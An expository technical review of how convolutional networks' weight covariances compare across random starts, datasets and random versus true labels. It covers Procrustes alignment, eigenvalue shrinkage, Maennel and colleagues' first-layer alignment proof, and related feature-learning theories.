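Suppose a hidden layer in one network has two channels, and some image produces the activations (3, 1). In a second network, the corresponding activations are always the sum and difference of the first network's, each divided by √2, so the same image produces (2.83, 1.41). A neuron in the first network's next layer has weights (1, 0) and outputs 3. The corresponding neuron in the second network has weights (0.71, 0.71) and also outputs 3. The two neurons compute the same thing, but their weight vectors are 45 degrees apart when compared directly.

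To correct for this, Guth and Ménard find the transformation that relates the two sets of activations and apply it to the weights as well. Let φ(x) and φ′(x) be the activations that an image x produces in the two networks. They look for the orthogonal matrix A (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection) that minimizes the average of ‖Aφ(x) − φ′(x)‖² over many images. This is the Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. Let M be the average of φ′(x)φ(x)ᵀ over the images. Singular value decomposition factors M as U S Vᵀ (a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation), and dropping the stretch S gives A = U Vᵀ. A neuron w in the first network then corresponds to Aw in the second, and the covariance matrix C of the first network's weights corresponds to A C Aᵀ. The first layer needs no alignment because its input is the pixels.

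In *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) explain why a rotation should be enough to align two networks. They treat the neurons of a layer as independent random draws from a common distribution. The inner product of the activations for two images is then an average over neurons, so in a wide layer it is nearly the same in every network. Two sets of vectors with the same inner products can differ only by an orthogonal transformation. For a single hidden layer of this kind, Guth and colleagues prove that the error left after alignment falls toward zero as the layer widens, at a rate that does not depend on the number of inputs. If the alignment can only reorder neurons, the known rate gets worse as the number of inputs grows.

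This model of trained networks needs to be checked against experiment. Guth and colleagues trained networks of different widths from different random starts. In a scattering network, a convolutional network with fixed wavelet filters and learned channel weights, they found that the alignment error fell at every layer as width increased. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the error fell in most layers, but in the last few it remained about as large as the activations. A separate comparison by Kapoor (2025) also supports the model, finding that Procrustes scores match each layer with its counterpart even in networks of different architectures.

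The ResNet result affects how to interpret any comparison of deep layers. The Procrustes method always returns a best rotation, even when the fit is poor. If two networks trained on the same images and labels cannot be aligned well near the output, low similarity there does not by itself show that the layers have specialized in different tasks. It has to be compared with the similarity between networks that differ only in their random initialization.

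### What a weight covariance captures

After alignment, Guth and Ménard compare covariance matrices instead of individual neurons. Earlier experiments by Guth and colleagues suggested that the covariances contain most of the information a network needs to classify images. In a small scattering network trained on CIFAR10, they kept only the part of a layer's weights that lay along about 30 of 128 eigenvectors, without losing accuracy. They also replaced the trained weights of a larger scattering network with random ones that had the same covariances. The new network classified 85 percent of the CIFAR10 test images correctly, or 89 percent after they retrained its classifier, compared with 92 percent for the original.

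On ImageNet, however, the same random replacement did not work at commonly used widths. Some neurons in these networks respond to specific kinds of object, which a covariance matrix does not capture. Two ImageNet networks with matching covariances therefore have neurons that, as populations, favour the same input directions with similar strength, but the networks may still compute different features.

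### Shrinking the eigenvalues

A deep layer has far more spatial filters than it takes to estimate their small covariance matrix. But a layer with 512 input and 512 output channels has only 512 neurons, with 5,120 weights each, so chance has a large effect on the covariance estimate for channel weights.

Donoho, Gavish and Johnstone (2013), in *Optimal Shrinkage of Eigenvalues in the Spiked Covariance Model*, analyse this situation with a model in which all the true eigenvalues are 1 except for a few larger ones, called spikes. For a trained layer, the 1s represent the random initialization and the spikes represent what training added. Even without spikes, the measured eigenvalues spread out between (1 − √γ)² and (1 + √γ)², where γ is the number of weights per neuron divided by the number of neurons. For γ = 1, the range is 0 to 4, so a measured eigenvalue of 3 may be pure noise.

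A spike that is strong enough to rise above this range comes out too large. If its true size is ℓ, the measured eigenvalue is λ = ℓ + γℓ/(ℓ − 1). Guth and Ménard undo this bias and then subtract the 1 that belongs to the initialization. A measured eigenvalue λ above (1 + √γ)² becomes

(λ − 1 − γ)/2 + √( ((λ + 1 − γ)/2)² − λ )

and any smaller one becomes 0.

When γ = 1, which in an ordinary weight matrix means equal numbers of input and output channels, a measured eigenvalue of 5 exceeds the threshold of 4. The first term is (5 − 2)/2 = 1.5 and the second is √(2.5² − 5) = √1.25 ≈ 1.12, so the eigenvalue shrinks to about 2.62. As a check, the true spike is ℓ ≈ 3.62, and 3.62 + 3.62/2.62 ≈ 5. The 2.38 removed, nearly half of the measured value, came from the initialization and from chance.

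Shrinkage corrects the eigenvalues but not the eigenvectors, which are also wrong. In this example, Donoho and colleagues' formula gives a cosine similarity of 0.79 between the measured eigenvector and the true one. If two networks had the same underlying covariance, their measured eigenvectors would be off in independent directions, so their similarity to each other would be about 0.79², or 0.62. Two real networks should therefore not be held to a standard of perfect agreement.

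Donoho and colleagues show that the optimal amount of shrinkage depends heavily on how one measures the error. The formula above is optimal for the operator norm, which counts only the largest error in any direction. The 5 should shrink to 1.62 under the sum of squared errors, and to less than 1 under two other common measures. With any of these three measures, weak eigenvectors would contribute less to everything computed from the shrunken values.

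In the factorized network, γ is much larger than 1 because the ten frozen filters multiply the number of inputs. In a layer with as many output as input channels, γ is 10 and the threshold is about 17.3. The method can then detect a direction only if training raises the variance along it to more than 4.2 times its initial value, so the comparison in these layers covers only directions that training amplified strongly. Donoho and colleagues state their results for γ up to 1, but the formula for the bias also holds for larger values.

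### Effective rank and covariance similarity

Guth and Ménard summarize the size of a learned covariance by its effective rank, the average rank of its eigenvectors weighted by their shrunken eigenvalues:

r_eff = Σ k·λ_k / Σ λ_k

Eigenvalues of 6, 3 and 1 give (6 + 6 + 3)/10 = 1.5. Ten equal eigenvalues give 5.5, so the measure is smaller than the number of directions in use.

To compare two covariance matrices C₁ and C₂, they use

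cos θ = ‖C₁^½ C₂^½‖₁ / √(tr C₁ · tr C₂)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the singular values and tr is the sum of the eigenvalues. The formula comes from the Bures–Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the neurons' weights to turn one covariance into the other. When the two matrices share their eigenvectors, the numerator is simply the sum of √(a·b) over the shared directions, where a and b are the two eigenvalues. The hypothetical populations A and B, with eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 0.25 and of 1, 4 and 0.25 for the same three patterns, give (2 + 2 + 0.25)/5.25, or 0.81. The score therefore drops when the strengths differ, even if the eigenvectors are identical. It is a stricter test than the one for spatial filters, where only the patterns had to match.

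Raw values of cos θ are hard to interpret because even unrelated covariance matrices overlap to some degree, so Guth and Ménard rescale them for each layer. On the new scale, 0 is the similarity between C₁ and a randomly rotated copy of itself, and 1 is the similarity between C₁ and a new estimate of it made from as many random neurons as the layer has. For example, if the raw similarity were 0.5, the random rotation gave 0.2 and the new estimate gave 0.8, the normalized similarity would be (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5. The rescaling accounts for the unavoidable error in the eigenvectors, provided that the weights are roughly Gaussian.

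### Different random starts and different datasets

All the comparisons use images of 32×32 pixels, so every network has the same layers and its filters cover the same area. Guth and Ménard began with two networks trained on ImageNet with true labels, starting from different random initial weights. The networks' leading channel eigenvectors were very similar, and the effective rank grew with depth. Their similarity is the most one can expect when the data differ as well.

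The comparison across datasets used CIFAR10, its first five classes, CIFAR100, and two sets of 100 ImageNet classes with no class in common. For every pair of datasets, similarity was high in the early and middle layers and fell gradually toward the output. Training sets with more classes or more varied images produced more relevant eigenvectors. Guth and Ménard had already reported in *On the universality of neural codes in vision* that networks trained on different image datasets learn weights with similar summary statistics.

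Some similarity between CIFAR10 and a subset of five of its classes is unsurprising. The two ImageNet subsets share no classes but come from the same collection. A CIFAR dataset and an ImageNet subset have neither in common, and the similarity holds for these pairs too, so shared classes or a shared source can't explain it. All the images are natural photographs, though, as they were in the spatial experiments.

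The maps of individual eigenvectors may make the agreement look stronger than it is. Guth and Ménard colour each pair of eigenvectors by how far its cosine similarity exceeds the chance level, which is 1/√d in d dimensions, and the scale reaches black at five times that level. With 5,120 inputs, the chance level is about 0.014, so a pair is already black at a similarity of 0.07. Black squares show that the agreement is real, but its size has to be read from the normalized covariance similarity.

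### True and random labels

The label experiment used all of ImageNet at 32×32 pixels. Two networks trained on the same random labels from different initializations had similar channel weights. So did two networks trained on independently drawn sets of random labels, up to about the fifth of the eight layers. The normalized similarity between networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random labels was only about 0.2. Only a few eigenvectors appeared under both conditions.

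These runs differed in several ways from the earlier ones, in which the spatial eigenvectors persisted under random labels, so the two results are not directly comparable.

| Setting | Spatial-filter experiment | Channel-weight experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial filters | Learned | Frozen |
| Image size | 224×224 | 32×32 |
| Augmentation with random labels | Off | On |
| Batch normalization with random labels | Removed | Kept |
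| Initial learning rate with random labels | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Training time, relative to true labels | Twice as long | Four times as long |

Augmentation is the most important of these differences because it encourages a network to ignore flips and shifts even when the labels are random. The networks trained on true labels also used augmentation, so if anything it should have made the two groups more alike, which makes their low similarity more striking.

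Training time is a more serious complication, because the random-label networks trained four times as long as the true-label ones. Guth and colleagues found that training a scattering network mostly stretches the population of weights along its leading eigenvectors, beginning with the strongest. Longer training could therefore change the eigenvalues and bring more eigenvectors above the threshold, and both changes would affect the covariance similarity. It would be less likely to replace the leading eigenvectors, which also matched poorly. The labels are probably the main cause, but a network trained on true labels for the longer time would have shown whether they are.

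Another problem is that differences build up from layer to layer. If the first few layers of two networks respond to different things, no rotation will align their activations, and the next layer's weights will look different whatever they compute. A similarity of 0.2 in a middle layer therefore does not show that this layer would still differ if both versions of it received the same input.

Even with these reservations, the contrast is large. Random labels distorted the spatial eigenvectors only slightly but changed most of the channel eigenvectors. A natural interpretation is that a layer learns from the images alone which local patterns to detect, and from the labels how to combine them across channels.

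Two independent sets of random labels have nothing in common for a network to learn, so when networks trained on them arrive at similar channel weights, the similarity must come from the images, the augmentation and the architecture. Channel weights can therefore take a reproducible form even when the labels carry no information about what the images contain, though this form differs from the one that true labels produce. Guth and Ménard suggest that the form may depend only on the amount of noise in the labels. They tested only entirely true and entirely random labels, so it is an open question whether a network with half its labels scrambled would fall in between.

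The low similarity is hard to reconcile with another result from Guth and colleagues. In a scattering network trained on the true CIFAR10 labels, they compared the eigenvectors of each layer's weights with the principal components of the activations entering that layer, which can be computed without labels. The principal components captured the weights almost as well as the weights' own eigenvectors, especially in the early layers. If the same held under random labels, the early layers of the two kinds of network should agree closely, since both are trained on the same images. Perhaps memorizing arbitrary labels pushes a network toward directions in which the activations vary less, where small differences between individual images might show up. That would be worth testing, as the scattering experiment used only true labels, a smaller dataset and a different architecture.

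### Does a shared encoding explain transfer learning?

In transfer learning, one trains a network on a large dataset, keeps most of its layers and retrains only the last few for a new task. Guth and Ménard argue that their results explain why this works. If networks trained on different datasets learn nearly the same weights in their early and middle layers, the layers that are kept are close to what training on the new data would have produced. Similarity declines toward the output, which also fits the practice of retraining the last layers.

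The argument is plausible, but Guth and Ménard report no transfer experiments. They did not check whether pairs of datasets with more similar channel weights also transfer better, or whether transfer begins to fail at the layers where the weights become less similar. Transfer also doesn't require similar weights, because borrowed layers only need to supply information that the new classifier can use. They might do so even if training on the new data would have produced different weights.

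A shared covariance may not be sufficient either. It describes the population of neurons only up to a rotation, and the scattering experiments showed that on ImageNet, random weights with the right covariance do not reproduce a trained network at ordinary widths. Networks trained on random labels would test the explanation well. Their spatial patterns are nearly the same as those of ordinary networks, but their channel weights are very different, so their layers should transfer noticeably worse if the explanation is right.

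### The universal weight subspace hypothesis

Kaushik and colleagues extend the idea of a common encoding to neural networks in general, hypothesizing that networks share weight directions. Most of their evidence comes from transformers and from small add-on modules that adapt language models to new tasks. Only their convolutional experiments concern filters, and what those experiments show depends on the details of the method.

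The clearest of these experiments used nine ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch on datasets ranging from ImageNet and Places365 to species, faces, house numbers and medical scans. Kaushik and colleagues describe the analysis in the main text as a decomposition of weight matrices, and give more specifics in the appendix on this experiment. They cut every convolutional layer into its k × k spatial filters, wrote each filter as a row of k² numbers, and stacked the rows from all the networks. They then computed the principal components of the stack and kept enough to account for a chosen share of the variance. Finally, they replaced each filter in a network with its projection onto those components and measured the network's accuracy without further training.

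The experiment therefore does test for shared spatial patterns, and the test is fairly demanding because in one version the components came only from the other eight networks. The table gives the average accuracy on five of the datasets. The original networks averaged 81.00 percent.

| Variance kept | Components from all nine networks | Components from the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62.71 | 56.69 |
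| 70% | 71.56 | 69.97 |
| 80% | 78.26 | 77.91 |
| 90% | 80.45 | 80.41 |
| 95% | 80.85 | 80.85 |

Leaving out the network in question makes almost no difference once the components cover 80 percent of the variance. Few components are needed. A ResNet-50 has about 1.26 million 3×3 filters, and in a related test Kaushik and colleagues count 2.10 million adjustable coefficients at the 80 percent level, or fewer than two patterns per filter on average. This is the numerical evidence that the comparison of VGG pictures lacked, and it includes images other than ordinary photographs. But the experiment has no baseline using a fixed set of smooth patterns chosen in advance, which might have done just as well.

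It does not test channel mixing. Every filter keeps its own coefficients, so each network can combine the shared patterns across channels in any way. In a 1×1 layer, a single component reproduces every weight exactly. The good results are therefore compatible with channel weights that differ completely from network to network.

The same limit applies to a test with 20 StyleGAN2 networks, convolutional image generators trained on faces, animals, artwork, maps and other subjects. Kaushik and colleagues again treated the filters as spatial vectors and projected those in nine of the 13 shared 3×3 layers, keeping 90 percent of the variance. A standard image quality score dropped by an average of only 0.004 from 3.208, but the individual pictures changed. The signal-to-noise ratio between original and reconstructed images was about 20 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of a tenth of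 the full brightness range.

Kaushik and colleagues regard both collections as too small for a good estimate of the common directions. They score each collection from the number of networks and the eigenvalues of their weights. The ResNet-50 networks scored only 0.018, well below the 0.2 they would like for a single layer. They take the good accuracy despite this low score as a sign that a larger collection would do even better. But the score does not measure whether the networks' directions agree, so a low value calls for caution and does not support the hypothesis.

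Kaushik and colleagues also state that their theoretical analysis does not prove universality, but one of their figure captions refers to "proving existence of universal subspaces". On their project page, they suggest that architecture shapes the geometry of the weights more than data does. The nine ResNets cannot support that comparison, because they all have the same architecture.

One of their theorems does address networks trained on the same kind of data. Let D be the distance between the dominant weight directions of two networks in one layer. In the next layer, the distance is then at most

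(2/δ) · (2ε + L·D)

where ε is the error from having finitely many training examples, δ is the gap that separates the dominant eigenvalues from the rest, and L is the sensitivity of a layer's input statistics to differences in the layer before. In the first layer, both networks receive the same images, so only the sampling error remains. With enough data, the two networks agree at every layer.

This bound does not include labels. The theorem assumes that training always selects the directions in which a layer's input varies most, and Kaushik and colleagues say that proving this for nonlinear networks in general is an open problem. If the assumption held for channel weights, networks trained on the same photographs with true and random labels would end up with the same dominant directions. Guth and Ménard's networks did not, which suggests that the assumption fails for channel weights under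 at least one of the two kinds of label.

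## Why first-layer filters align with image statistics when labels are random

Guth and Ménard observed that the spatial patterns persist when the labels are random, but they did not derive the patterns from the training procedure. Maennel and colleagues had partly done so for the first layer in 2020. They proved that, under certain conditions, training on random labels gives the first-layer weights a covariance matrix with the same eigenvectors as that of the data. One could then find these eigenvectors by analysing the images, without training a network.

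### The alignment proposition

The proposition assumes that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ_x, and that the initial first-layer weights come from an isotropic distribution, which no rotation changes. The network trains on random labels by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each adjustment from a small batch of examples. A filter w picked at random from the trained first layer then has mean zero and a covariance matrix Σ_w that is aligned with Σ_x, so the two matrices have the same eigenvectors whenever the eigenvalues of Σ_x are distinct. In a convolutional layer the inputs are patches, and the proposition also assumes that these are independent and do not overlap.

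The proof pairs every possible training run with a mirrored run that is equally likely. To keep the argument simple, suppose again that patches have three pixels, and that the eigenvectors of the data are the flat, slope and bump patterns, with three different eigenvalues. Every patch and every filter is then a weighted sum of these three patterns.

1. Reverse the slope in every patch of the training set, so that an amount b becomes −b, and leave the flat and bump amounts alone. In centred Gaussian data, the three amounts are independent and symmetric around zero, so the altered patches are exactly as likely as the originals.
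2. Keep every label. Random labels have no connection to the images, so the altered images with the old labels are as likely a training set as the original one.
3. Reverse the slope in every initial first-layer filter as well. Because the initial distribution is isotropic, the altered filters are as likely as the originals.
4. Train both networks. The first layer uses a patch only through its inner product with each filter, where the two reversals cancel, since (−b)(−b′) = bb′. The later layers therefore receive the same numbers in both runs and get the same updates. The gradient for each first-layer filter is also the same, except that its slope part has the opposite sign. After every step of gradient descent, the filters of the mirrored network are still those of the original with the slope reversed.
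5. Every run now has an equally likely partner in which the filters' slope amounts have the opposite sign. Averaged over all runs, the product of the slope and flat amounts must equal its own negative, so it is zero.

The same argument applies to every pair of patterns, so the amounts of any two patterns in a filter are uncorrelated across filters. The three patterns are therefore the eigenvectors of Σ_w. If two data eigenvectors share an eigenvalue, any rotation in the plane they span can replace the reversal, so the filters must have equal variance in every direction of that plane.

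The proof holds for any later layers, loss function, number of classes, learning rate and length of training. It does not cover AdaGrad or Adam, two popular optimizers that rescale the step for each weight separately, although Maennel and colleagues remark that it does. Adam's first step keeps only the signs of the gradient, so a gradient of (3, 1) gives a step in the direction (1, 1). Taking the step in axes rotated by 45 degrees and then rotating back gives the direction (1, 0) instead. Because the step depends on the choice of axes, Step 4 fails for such an optimizer.

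Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) state in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* that SGD and momentum with Gaussian initial weights respect every rotation of the data, whereas Adam and AdaGrad respect only reorderings and sign changes of the inputs. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) proves the same contrast between SGD and Adam, and *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) covers gradient descent with and without momentum. Mirroring a patch only reorders its pixels, so a network trained with Adam should keep the mirror symmetry of its images. The proposition guarantees nothing beyond that for Adam. The transfer experiments of Maennel and colleagues used SGD with momentum, which the proof covers.

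Σ_w averages over random draws of images, labels and initial weights. A single finite network is one draw, so its filters match the prediction only approximately. The proposition also does not determine the eigenvalues of Σ_w, and untrained weights satisfy it trivially.

### Measuring misalignment on CIFAR10

Adding up the angles between matching eigenvectors would be a poor test of the proposition, since nearly equal eigenvalues make the eigenvectors unstable. Maennel and colleagues instead measure how easily one could distinguish Σ_w from the nearest matrix that is aligned with the data, given samples from both. For data eigenvectors v_i, their misalignment score is

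M = Σ_i ( √( (v_iᵀ Σ_w v_i) · (v_iᵀ Σ_w⁻¹ v_i) ) − 1 )

If v_i is an eigenvector of Σ_w with eigenvalue τ², the two factors are τ² and 1/τ², and the term is zero; otherwise the term is positive. Suppose a population of filters has variances 4 and 1 along two axes, and the data eigenvectors lie at 45 degrees to those axes. The factors are then 2.5 and 0.625 for both eigenvectors, and the score is 0.5. If the variances are 1.1 and 1, the same 45-degree misalignment gives a score of only about 0.002, because the variances are nearly equal.

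The test network had a convolutional layer with 256 filters of size 3×3, followed by a fully connected layer of 64 neurons. Each filter spans three colour channels, so it has 27 weights. Maennel's group trained the network on CIFAR10 for 40 epochs with random labels, and again with real ones. With both kinds of label, the score against the eigenvectors of the image patches stayed very small throughout training compared with the score against a random set of perpendicular directions. Untrained filters would have scored zero against the random directions too, so the result is not the trivial alignment of untrained filters.

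They are a lenient comparison, however. Symmetry and smoothness alone determine much of what image eigenvectors look like, so generic smooth patterns, such as those of the discrete cosine transform, might also have scored well. The experiment shows that the filters vary along image-like directions, but not how precisely they follow the statistics of CIFAR10 in particular.

To visualize the alignment, Maennel and colleagues trained 70 wide residual networks on CIFAR10 with random labels, each with 64 first-layer filters of size 5×5, for a total of 4,480 filters. Several of the ten strongest weight eigenvectors each resembled a single eigenvector of the image patches, while others were blends of two. For example, the two strongest mixed the same pair of image eigenvectors in nearly equal parts, with coefficients of 0.65 and −0.71 in one and 0.71 and 0.67 in the other.

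Maennel's group attribute the blending to the closeness of the two weight eigenvalues, 0.019 and 0.017. But when they compared two separate groups of 30 networks from this experiment, the strongest eigenvectors agreed with a cosine similarity of 0.974 and the next strongest with 0.958. An even blend produced purely by chance would probably have varied more between the groups, so part of the discrepancy may be a real departure from the proposition rather than sampling error. Noise is a serious problem for the weaker eigenvectors, and the similarity between the two groups was only 0.598 for the eleventh. The image eigenvectors are much easier to estimate, and two halves of CIFAR10 agreed on all of them with similarities above 0.975.

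### The transfer function

The remaining unknown is the strength of the filters along each eigenvector v_i. Let σ_i be the standard deviation of the data along v_i, and τ_i that of the filters. Maennel and colleagues call the mapping from σ_i to τ_i the transfer function, f(σ). If we knew f, we could compute the whole covariance matrix of the first-layer weights from the data covariance.

On artificial Gaussian data, the function looked smooth and usually rose to a peak before falling, although sometimes it only rose or only fell. Three fully connected networks with two hidden layers show how its shape varied.

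| Shape of f | Input dimensions | Data variances | Width of first layer | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 10 | 1 to 1.9 | 2,048 | 10,000 |
| Rises, then falls | 30 | 0.1 to 3.0 | 2,048 | 10,000 |
| Rises | 30 | 0.1 to 3.0 | 256 | 2,000 |

The data for the last two networks had the same covariance, but the curve falls at high variance for only one of them. So the size of the network and of the training set can change the strength of each direction without changing the directions themselves. On CIFAR10, the convolutional test network's curve was rougher but also rose and then fell, with both random and real labels.

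Maennel and colleagues offer an informal explanation, which they describe as speculation, for why the curve rises and then falls. A direction with more variance produces larger gradients, which act like a higher learning rate, so the weights along it grow faster. This would explain the rise. But a direction with very high variance can dominate a filter's output, because direction i contributes τ_i²σ_i² to the output's variance on average. For 5×5 patches of CIFAR10, the largest data eigenvalue is 12.3 and the next is 1.45, so with equal weights the leading direction would contribute about 8.5 times as much as the next. If the other directions contain useful information, a network can reduce its errors by giving the leading one less weight, which would explain the fall. Chowers and Weiss later found a formula that predicts the curve's shape.

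### Real photographs and real labels

Photographs violate several of the proposition's assumptions. Reversing the slope of a patch gives its mirror image, which is about as common as the original. Reversing its overall brightness while keeping its edges gives a different kind of picture, which may not be as common. The argument still holds with one such exception, because reversing either member of a pair is enough to make their average product zero. With two or more exceptions, some pairs of patterns could become correlated across the filters.

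*Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias* (Luo and Shen, 2026) restates the proposition for any data distribution with covariance Σ_x, but covariance alone does not guarantee alignment. Suppose two uncorrelated components of the data have equal variance, but one is always 1 or −1 and the other is nearly always zero and occasionally very large. Alignment would require the filters to have equal variance along both components. But exchanging the two changes the distribution, so the symmetry argument does not apply, and training could easily favour one of them.

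Another problem is that when patches overlap, the mirrored training set in step 1 may not correspond to any set of images. Neighbouring 3×3 patches share six of their nine pixels when the filter moves one pixel at a time. Reversing one pattern in a patch changes the shared pixels, but this generally does not reverse the same pattern in the neighbour. Even without overlap, neighbouring patches in a photograph resemble each other, while the proposition treats them as independent.

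To find out which of these violations matters most, Maennel and colleagues moved from ideal data to real images in stages. They cropped CIFAR10 images to 27×27 pixels and used 3×3 filters that moved three pixels at a time, so that the patches did not overlap. They began with Gaussian patches that had the covariance of real ones, then let the covariance depend on the position in the image. Next they used real patches but shuffled them between images, so that neighbouring patches no longer came from the same image. The transfer function barely changed in these stages. It departed clearly from the smooth rise and fall only when they restored the original images, and it departed further when they moved the filters two pixels at a time and then one.

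The non-Gaussian distribution of individual patches therefore seems to matter less than the dependence between patches. However, this experiment tracked the transfer function, not the misalignment score, so it does not show how much each violation disturbs the eigenvectors. The best available evidence on that is the small misalignment score for ordinary, overlapping CIFAR10 patches.

Step 2 fails for real labels because, when the label depends on the image, the altered images with their old labels are no longer as likely as the originals. However, Maennel and colleagues point out that a patch as small as 3×3 pixels is nearly independent of the label. A smooth blue patch can come from a picture of an airplane, a bird or a ship, and a vertical edge can come from almost anything. If the patches of every class have nearly the same distribution, the reversal in step 1 is about as harmless within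 each class as it is in the whole dataset, and the proof still approximately holds.

This reasoning has a gap, because the updates to a filter depend on whole images. Hundreds of patches together can reveal a class even if each one reveals almost nothing, and the later layers pass that information back to the filters. The CIFAR10 test suggests that this has little effect on the eigenvectors for 3×3 filters. Larger filters should be more sensitive to labels, and a fully connected first layer should be even more sensitive because it takes in the whole image.

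A symmetry argument also shows how labels that depend strongly on the input can affect the filters. *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) treats isotropic data whose labels depend only on the component along one unit vector w*. Rotations around w* still leave the problem unchanged, so the weight covariance must have the form c_⊥ I + (c_* − c_⊥) w*w*ᵀ. The filters can therefore have a different variance along w* (c_*) than in all other directions (c_⊥), even though the data have the same variance in every direction.

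### Faster training after random labels

If a network learns something about images from random labels, that should help it with a new task. Maennel and colleagues trained VGG16, a deeper relative of VGG-11, on 20,000 CIFAR10 images with random labels. They then replaced its last layer and continued training on 25,000 other images. The network fitted the new images faster than one that started from scratch, whether the new labels were real or random. With real labels, however, its final test accuracy was lower.

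Part of such a speed-up can have a trivial cause. Training with the usual classification loss makes weights larger, which changes the effective learning rate in the next round of training. When Maennel's group removed this effect by scaling each layer's weights back to their initial norm (the square root of the sum of their squares), some of the speed-up remained.

One experiment tested whether the covariance of the filters explains the speed-up in a small network with one convolutional layer of 64 filters. It replaced the filters learned under random labels with new ones drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance matrix. Averaged over 12 runs, the new filters sped up training almost exactly as much as the learned ones had. The covariance is therefore enough to produce the speed-up in this small network, and the individual filters do not matter.

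Maennel's group extended the idea to deeper layers without pretraining. For the first of three convolutional layers, they computed the eigenvectors of the image patches and used the 16 with the largest eigenvalues as the layer's 16 filters, scaled by a made-up curve that rises and then falls. They ran the training images through this layer and built the second layer in the same way from patches of its output, then repeated the process for the third. The table gives the test accuracy after 100 steps of training on real CIFAR10 labels, by the number of specially initialized layers.

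| Starting filters | No layers | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest eigenvectors, strengths from the curve | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Strongest eigenvectors, equal strengths | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Weakest eigenvectors, equal strengths | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Filters pretrained on random labels | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

The choice of eigenvectors matters a lot, but their relative strengths hardly matter once two or three layers are in place. After 1,000 steps, the recipe with the curve still nearly matches pretraining in test accuracy (0.56 against 0.57), but its training accuracy is lower (0.68 against 0.78, with 0.58 for an ordinary start). Pretraining on random labels therefore helps a network fit the training set in some way that the recipe does not reproduce.

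The recipe shows that aligned filters are a good starting point, which could be true even if pretraining produced different ones. So it also does not prove that deeper layers align with their inputs under random labels.

Luo and Shen have since used random labels to adapt a language model to images. They gave GPT-2 a new input layer for image patches, trained it on randomly labelled photographs, and then tested its features with a linear classifier. They report that random-label training improved accuracy by 11.5 percent on CIFAR10 and 14.1 percent on CIFAR100, and that starting from language-trained weights raised the gains to 19.6 and 21.3 percent. *Less Data, Faster Training* (2026) proves that a simplified two-phase procedure converges, in which a network trains on a small set with random labels before it trains on real ones.

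### When pretraining on random labels slows a network down

Pretraining on random labels does not always speed up later training. In the VGG16 experiment, changing the scale of the initial weights, using 50 random classes instead of five, and making small changes to the other settings turned the speed-up into a slowdown. When Maennel and colleagues trained more than 3,000 networks with varied settings, pretraining often helped and rarely hurt. But in one set of ImageNet runs, with at most 50,000 images for pretraining, only ResNet18 benefited. The researchers had not rescaled ResNet18's weights, so larger weights may explain its advantage.

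They traced the slowdown in VGG16 to neurons in the later layers. Memorizing arbitrary labels makes these neurons specialize, so they respond to fewer and fewer images during training. When the task changes, many of them stop responding altogether. A rectifier whose input is negative for every image outputs zero and passes no gradient back, so the weights feeding it stop changing and the neuron cannot recover. The drop in activity was abrupt and permanent, but much milder in the runs where pretraining helped.

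Losing some neurons does less harm to a wider network. In networks with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 64, 128 or 1,024 neurons, greater width reduced the slowdown. Alignment in the early layers and specialization in the later ones therefore have opposing effects, and which is stronger depends on the settings. A finding that random-label pretraining hurts a network is therefore not evidence against alignment in its first layer.

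### Theory for deeper layers

The symmetry proof does not extend past the first layer. The second layer's inputs are rectifier outputs, which are never negative, so they are neither centred nor Gaussian. They also change during training, in a way that depends on the labels. Guth and colleagues therefore have to estimate the weight covariances of deeper layers from trained networks, which they name as a limitation of their model.

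The theorem of Kaushik and colleagues assumes that each layer selects the directions in which its input varies most. The transfer function also shows that this assumption can fail even in the first layer. Where f decreases, the filters are strongest along the directions in which the data vary least, so a network's filters can have all the same eigenvectors as the data but in the opposite order.

Another line of work explains a layer's filters by the network's sensitivity to the layer's input instead of the statistics of that input. The gradient of the network's output with respect to the layer's input shows which small changes would affect the output most. Multiplying the gradient's entries in pairs and averaging the products over the training examples gives a matrix called the average gradient outer product. *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (2023) proposes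 that the filter covariance in any convolutional layer is proportional to this matrix, computed over patches, and reports high correlations between the two in AlexNet, VGG and residual networks trained on ImageNet. Labels can influence a layer's weights under this rule because they determine what the output has to be sensitive to.

The rule began as an empirical guess called the Neural Feature Ansatz. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves a version for linear networks with L layers, in which the covariance is proportional to the matrix raised to the power 1/L. It also constructs nonlinear networks that fit their training data arbitrarily well but violate the rule.

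Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derive an exact alternative. Let W be the weight matrix of any layer, h(x_i) the layer's input for example i, and ∇ℓ_i the gradient of the loss with respect to that input. If training has converged with weight decay of strength λ on n examples, then

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σ_i ∇ℓ_i h(x_i)ᵀ

The formula has a two-line proof. At convergence, the weight decay term for W exactly cancels the gradient of the loss, and multiplying this equation by Wᵀ gives the formula. In five-layer fully connected networks trained on CIFAR10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the formula generally matched the weights better than the Neural Feature Ansatz did. But it cannot predict the weights in advance, because the gradients on its right-hand side come from the trained network. It also does not apply to the networks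 of Maennel and colleagues or of Guth and Ménard, who all trained without weight decay.

*Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest analogue of first-layer alignment. They argue that in a fully connected hidden layer, WᵀW becomes proportional to the average of h hᵀ, which equals the covariance of the layer's input when that input has zero mean. This happens because gradient noise, which expands the weights, balances weight decay, which shrinks them. On centred data, the same rule would make the first layer's transfer function a straight line through zero, but the CIFAR10 curves do not have this shape. This does not contradict the theory, which covers only fully connected layers. Ziyin and colleagues also expect the rule to hold better in later layers and find that alignment weakens as weight decay decreases.

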